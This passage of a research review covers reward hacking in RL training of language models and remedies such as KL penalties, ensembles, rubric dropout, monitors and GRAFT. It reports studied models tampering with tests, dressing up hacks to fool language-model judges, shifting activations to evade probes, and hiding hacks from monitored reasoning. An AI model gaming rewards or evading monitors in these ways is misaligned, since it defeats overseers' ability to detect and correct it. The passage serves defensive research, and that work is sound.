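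In simulated training, the paper varied how common a trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality, and the equation closely matched how the trait spread. The paper then applied the equation to small language models. Someone has to name the trait and measure it in each answer, so the equation can help explain a change already noticed but won't find new ones.

### Cost, access and untested assumptions

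The table compares what each detection method requires.

| Method | Access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier fuzzing | The verifier and a stricter version | Writing the generator |
| Exposure | The judge, the starting policy and a list of patterns | About 4,000 sampled answers, plus tests of the judge |
| SimHack | The training environment and a hack detector | Ten small training runs |
| Second evaluator | Saved answers and an evaluator with different errors | Grading answers from every checkpoint |
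| Log-reading agent | Prompts, answers, rubrics and scores | Running the agent |
| Self-internalisation gap | The policy's token probabilities and the rubrics | About 3,000 sampled answers per checkpoint |
| PRIME questions | Checkpoints and a set of known hacks | Questioning the policy and grading its replies |
| Latent-space distance | A reward model with an information bottleneck | Training that reward model |

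An outside auditor who doesn't have the model's weights could still grade saved answers or use an agent to read the logs. Measuring the self-internalisation gap requires token probabilities, and PRIME's activation tests require the weights, so in practice these two methods are better suited to the developer.

Most of the evidence comes from exploits that the researchers planted or already knew about. Ray wrote the flawed verifiers, Lyu's team put the bad answers into the training data, and the CHERRL team chose the biases. SimHack and PRIME used environments with known loopholes. These experiments show that a detector can find or forecast a kind of hack that someone has already described. The self-internalisation gap is an exception because the judges' errors in that experiment arose naturally, but this method depends on the rubric being right.

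Most of these tests used runs in which hacking was likely. When hacking is rarer, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the runs with hacking and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If half of all runs involve hacking, 90% of its alarms are correct. If 5% do, only 32% are correct, and a developer may start to ignore the alarms.

Reading a random sample of answers doesn't require a list of known exploits, and it is how Liu and colleagues discovered their policy's deceptive strategy. If a hack appears in 3% of answers, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The reader still has to recognise it, which is hardest on tasks where people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

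## Limiting over-optimisation

The simplest way to limit over-optimisation is to optimise less, by drawing fewer samples in best-of-n, stopping training early, or penalising KL divergence from the starting policy. These measures limit how far the policy can exploit errors in the score, but they don't correct those errors, and they also limit how much the policy can genuinely improve.

### Training less

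If a hack makes up 1% of the starting policy's answers to a prompt and earns one point more reward than every other answer, it makes up 99.6% of the optimal policy's answers under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1. Keeping it below 10% requires a coefficient of about 0.42. That coefficient would also limit an excellent answer to 10% if it started at 1% and had the same reward advantage.

A single divergence figure also does not show what has changed. A slight, harmless change of style that adds 0.02 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a 500-token answer. A coding policy that overwrites its tests in 1% of answers can switch to doing so every time with a divergence of only ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. A penalty loose enough to allow the change in style would therefore also allow the hack. Averaging over prompts makes a large change on a few prompts even harder to detect, since a shift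 of 10 nats on one prompt in 100 adds only 0.1 nats to the average.

In experiments, the KL penalty has often failed to prevent hacking. Gao and colleagues found that it did no more than early stopping would have. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used a KL penalty in every training run. On a set of hard programming problems with a known loophole, the model learned to hack in all ten runs that had no other safeguard.

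Early stopping works if the developer knows when to stop, and occasional grading by a stronger judge can help show when that is. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the model on a separate benchmark, HealthBench-Hard. The scores Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores kept rising to 72%. Claude costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, which is too expensive for grading every training answer but affordable for occasional checks. A developer who made these checks could have kept the version from around step 240.

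Using a smaller n in best-of-n involves the same trade-off. The right n depends on how accurate the score is, so Aouad and colleagues base n on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

### Scoring with several reward models

A developer can also make the score more cautious, so that it gives less credit to answers whose quality is in doubt. One way is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for an ensemble of k reward models with scores R₁ to Rₖ:

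mean: R̄ = (1/k) · Σᵢ Rᵢ

minimum: minᵢ Rᵢ

mean minus variance: R̄ − λ · (1/k) · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)².

The constant λ sets the price of disagreement. This invented example uses three reward models and λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and accurate | 2.0 | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| Exploits one model's error | 1.0 | 5.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
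| Exploits an error all three share | 1.0 | 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the accurate one because a single score of 5.0 outweighs two low ones. The other two rules correct this. All three rules put the last answer first because the models agree on it, which makes them appear certain.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five proxies. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the preference labels at random to imitate disagreement among human labellers. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, or about 8.4 nats, the minimum and mean-minus-variance rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean rule over-optimised when the labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final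 gold score over single models by about 30% when the labels were exact and about 75% when they were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious ensemble rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a penalty 20 times as large, which clearly lowered the final gold score.

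The members of these ensembles were trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the examples. Their scores could differ where errors came from chance in training, but they would all learn any consistent bias in the labels. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score couldn't reveal such a bias. Later in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* They found that ensembles worked better when the members had been pretrained separately, but that every member still scored some hacks too highly.

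### Planning for the worst reward that fits

An ensemble samples a few of the rewards that might be true. Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 work on correlated proxies, instead consider every reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy on the starting policy's answers. Their method looks for the policy π that does best under the least favourable of these rewards:

maximise over π the minimum over R of E_π[R].

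The minimum has an exact formula. Measure all rewards in standard deviations from their average under the starting policy. Any reward in the set then equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Optimising the proxy improves the first part by r times the proxy gain g. In the worst case, the remainder is lowest exactly where the new policy has become more likely to go. The gain in true reward is then

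r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the starting policy. Subtracting g² means that the penalty applies only to movement that the proxy gain doesn't account for. Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method charges for all movement.

For best-of-n with normally distributed proxy scores, the formula gives these worst-case gains, in standard deviations.

| Samples (n) | r = 0.9 | r = 0.71 |
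|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.70 | −0.19 |
| 100 | −0.60 | −2.86 |

A developer planning for the worst case would draw about eight samples with the more accurate proxy and only three or four with the other. But if the errors are independent and normal, this developer would give up the true gain of about 1.2 that the best of 16 brings at r = 0.71.

In five simulated environments modelled on real problems, the method consistently achieved higher worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. It also had higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations. The advantage in worst-case reward is partly expected, because the method maximises that reward. A variant for rewards that are weighted sums of known features also lets a developer see which features drive the worst case, and therefore where the policy is vulnerable.

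The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set. A developer who doesn't know r has to choose a value for it, and a value that is too high makes the method overconfident. Measuring r requires true rewards for some of the starting policy's answers. The method also needs an accurate estimate of how far the policy has moved. This is harder to get for long texts than for small simulated environments because the probability ratios in χ² can become very large.

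### Dropping part of the rubric at each step

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step of training. Many rubrics also share generic criteria, such as "well-organized", so one habit can earn credit on thousands of prompts. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random fraction f of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all the answers in a group with the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

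Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and training uses a random five. An answer that beats its group on one criterion has a lead of 0.2 if that criterion is in use and 0 otherwise. An answer that beats its group on five criteria has an average lead of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Updates that depend on a single criterion are therefore noisier, relative to their size, than updates that reward a broad improvement.

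However, dropout leaves the average lead of each answer unchanged. Yang and colleagues prove that, before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, dropout changes the expected update only by an overall scale. A shortcut that received undeserved credit without dropout still receives it on average, so the benefit must come from the added noise. Yang and colleagues treat this explanation as an intuition and have not established the mechanism.

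They tested it with three sizes of Qwen3 model on two pairs of training and test sets, one medical and one scientific. This table shows the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, when hacking was well under way.

| Model | Test | No dropout | f ≈ 30% | f ≈ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B | Medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B | Medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
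| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped in nearly every case, barely changed the reward on the training rubrics and required no extra calls to the judge. But it only slowed the decline. The 8-billion-parameter model's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points when dropout removed half the criteria. The peak without dropout was 67.5, about ten points above the average late in training with dropout. A developer with access to the stronger judge would therefore have gained more from stopping training early than from dropout.

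Removing criteria at random works less well when several of them state the same requirement. If three criteria do so and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout*, a variant in the same paper, groups similar criteria and removes each group as a unit. This raised the stronger judge's scores further at the same dropout rate. Neither version can add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

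### Attacking and repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, which targets criteria missing from a rubric. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that adds that Paris is in Asia receives full marks.

RubricArmor looks for such answers before any reinforcement learning. A language model writes an answer that should satisfy the whole rubric while containing a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the verifier gives the answer full marks and a separate quality judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the attacking answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an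 accepted revision.

The resulting rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. Looking for weaknesses without writing the attacking answers lowered this accuracy to 71.7%, and writing answers without trying to exploit the rubric lowered it to 72.8%.

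Training is a better test of rubrics than accuracy on fixed pairs, and policies trained with RubricArmor's rubrics did best in 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. However, the method doesn't adapt as the policy changes. The same language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also served as the attacker, the repairer and both reviewers, so a defect that it doesn't detect will remain after every round.

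### Penalising or dropping flagged answers

A developer can use a monitor to find hacks and act only on those, rather than changing the score for every answer. Wong and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on programming problems that the model could pass by overwriting the function that runs the tests. One monitor was a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B, and the other was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads Qwen3-4B's internal activations. The team repeated each experiment ten times and counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers or if Qwen3-4B almost stopped producing correct answers.

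Subtracting a penalty from the reward of flagged answers gave little protection, and most runs still learned to hack. With the judge as monitor, the policy's success rate, measured with the loophole closed, ended at 12.7%, only slightly above where it started.

In this environment, a program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, so a hack earned 3.5. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks and each one caught is penalised 3 points, a hack earns 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and earns more on average, about 1.25 points after allowing for false alarms. But if the policy learns to write hacks that the monitor catches less than 75% of the time, hacking earns more again.

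Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that when a violation brings more expected reward than compliance, even after penalties, training can favour policies that treat safety rules as obstacles to get around. More training can then make such a policy better at evading the monitor and less safe. Baum concludes that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive.

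Wong and colleagues found that policies evaded the judge in simple ways. The policies put an explanation after the code in 29% of their hacks, compared with 5% in runs without a monitor, and more often printed labelled test cases to make the program look legitimate. These tactics also worked against other judges. The training judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the runs that the team examined, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

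Policies trained with the probe first found hacks that it already missed. Later, their activations changed so that the probe gave lower scores even to text it would once have flagged. The policies may have learned to hide the hacks from the probe, or repeated hacking during training may have stopped them from representing hacking as deceptive. In either case, the developer loses a tool for examining the model's internals.

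As with verifiers, random errors were much less harmful than real monitors' errors. The team built artificial monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. Monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. Four language-model judges with similar accuracy before training performed very differently as monitors. The most capable, GLM 5.1, left the policy with a success rate of 19.4%.

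*Screening* drops flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, so the policy receives less information about what the monitor detects. With the probe, this prevented the change in internal activations, but policies still used hacks that the probe had missed from the start. With the judge, screening had no advantage over a penalty. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more often. The strongest was proportional to the monitor's score and worth twice the reward for correctness, but 40% of runs broke down under it. In these runs, the policy gave only wrong answers while its activations shifted to lower the probe's score.

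Wong and colleagues then combined their best choices: a lower threshold for flagging answers, easier problems, and either a more capable judge or a probe used for screening. They tested the combinations in two other environments. In medical conversations, where the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the improved judge reduced the hacking rate by 23.2 points with no loss of performance, and the improved probe reduced it by 22.4 points with a loss of 1.2. In short biographies, where the hack was to invent facts, the improved judge reduced the rate by 86.2 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9 because it caught just 30% of the hacks that emerged in training.

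The improved judge did well, but the team knew the loopholes in advance and tested only one small model. In a production run, the hacks are likely to be more varied, and the developer may not know what to look for.

### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads this reasoning may find a hack openly described. If training penalises the hacks that the monitor finds, the policy can avoid the penalty either by not hacking or by hacking without mentioning it. For example, if a hack earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average and mentioning a hack subtracts 2, the policy earns the most by hacking without mentioning it.

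Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how this happened by accident at Google when a training run applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

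If the features of the solutions are a fair measure of hacking, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, although a developer who watched only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. On the same scale, the number of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Incriminating words therefore declined much more than disclosed hacks did.

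Google compared this with a similar run that didn't expose the reasoning to the penalty. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The experiment was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other training. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

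Exempting the reasoning from the penalty may not be enough. Baum argues that training can favour *motivated reasoning*, in which a model produces reasoning that justifies a violation, even when the reasoning is never scored. Training that makes a rewarded action more likely also makes the reasoning that led to it more likely.

### Confining hacks to removable parameters

A monitor's verdict can also decide which parts of the model an answer changes, while the reward stays the same. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* with a method called GRAFT. They freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons to each layer, a *retain adapter* for wanted behaviour and a *forget adapter* for unwanted behaviour. Training then follows these rules:

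- The policy writes its answers with both adapters switched on.
- If the monitor doesn't flag an answer, the answer updates both adapters.
- If the monitor flags an answer, it updates only the forget adapter, at double strength.
- In separate tasks that can't be hacked, called *anchor* tasks, the policy works and learns with only the retain adapter.

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. A hack that escapes the monitor receives no more reward than one the monitor catches, so training does not push the policy towards undetectable hacks.

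Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT with Qwen3-8B in the Countdown-Code environment, where a model can solve an arithmetic problem or tamper with the test. The monitor detected only one kind of tampering, replacing the test with one that always passes. Without intervention, the policy did this in most of its answers. With a reward penalty, it never did this, but in about 26% of its answers it removed a different check from the test, a kind of tampering the monitor couldn't detect.

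Under GRAFT, the policy used the detectable hack in up to 38% of answers during training. Deleting the forget adapter then reduced hacking of every kind to nearly zero. On a version of the task that can't be hacked, the remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. The drop in hacking depended on using the monitor to separate the updates. Without that separation, a model trained with the same two adapters still hacked in about 22% of answers after the deletion.

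Undetectable hacks also appeared much less often in this experiment because the policy already had an easy hack that earned full reward, so it had little to gain from finding another. This can't explain all the results. In some of six simpler environments, a 135-million-parameter model used both detectable and undetectable hacks throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter greatly reduced both. Penalising flagged answers and filtering them out each produced policies that used almost only undetectable hacks in those environments. The forget adapter may learn something common to all the hacks, so that undetected ones add little to the retain adapter, but Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for this as limited.

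The team also tried a version of GRAFT for ordinary fine-tuning, using Qwen3-32B and records of coding agents at work. Half the records contained hacks, and the monitor had labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt told the trained models to cheat, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, most methods rarely led to hacking, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. They trained one model per method and tested each on 99 tasks.

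GRAFT can remove useful skills too, since honest answers update both adapters and some of what the policy learns from them may end up in the forget adapter. Performance on the intended task was often lower than with a reward penalty. If the policy hacks every time during training, there are no honest answers to learn from. Anchor tasks may also be hard to find. Leaving them out made no significant difference in Countdown-Code, but performance fell almost to zero in two of the simpler environments.

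The reinforcement-learning tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters, single-turn tasks, and simple rule-based monitors. Ward and colleagues did not test the method with a language model as the monitor. They chose environments in which penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often developers would need the method.

### Which remedies need new information

This table compares what each remedy needs from outside the training loop with the failure that remains.

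| Remedy | Outside information needed | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or smaller n | None, but a second evaluator helps to set the limit | Cheap exploits fit within the limit |
| Early stopping | A second evaluator during training | No improvement after the stopping point |
| Ensemble | None beyond the original comparisons | Errors that all members share |
| Robust optimisation | True quality of some of the starting policy's answers | A wrongly chosen correlation |
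| Rubric Dropout | None | The decline continues more slowly |
| RubricArmor | None, but the attacking model must recognise defects | Defects that it misses |
| Penalty or screening | Examples of hacks to calibrate the monitor | Hacks that escape the monitor |
| GRAFT | A monitor that catches some hacks, and usually tasks that can't be hacked | Undetected hacks unlike the detected ones |

A KL penalty and Rubric Dropout mostly delay the decline. They add no information about which answers are good, so a policy that keeps training can still learn to exploit errors in the score. The same is true of CREAM, which softens a model's own preferences when they change between rounds. Ensembles can prevent a decline caused by the quirks of one reward model, but not one caused by the labels.

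Retraining a reward model on comparisons of the policy's latest answers adds information, and so does checking majority votes by running code. Both have to be repeated as the policy changes.

A developer can sometimes reduce hacking by giving the policy more chances to earn the reward without it. When Wong and colleagues replaced some of their hard programming problems with easier ones, the starting success rate rose from 20% to 49%, and the share of unmonitored runs in which the policy hacked fell from 100% to 60%. In those runs, hacking began about 70 steps later on average. To check whether the easier problems had only delayed hacking, they extended the runs from 400 to 800 steps, and the frequency of hacking hardly changed.
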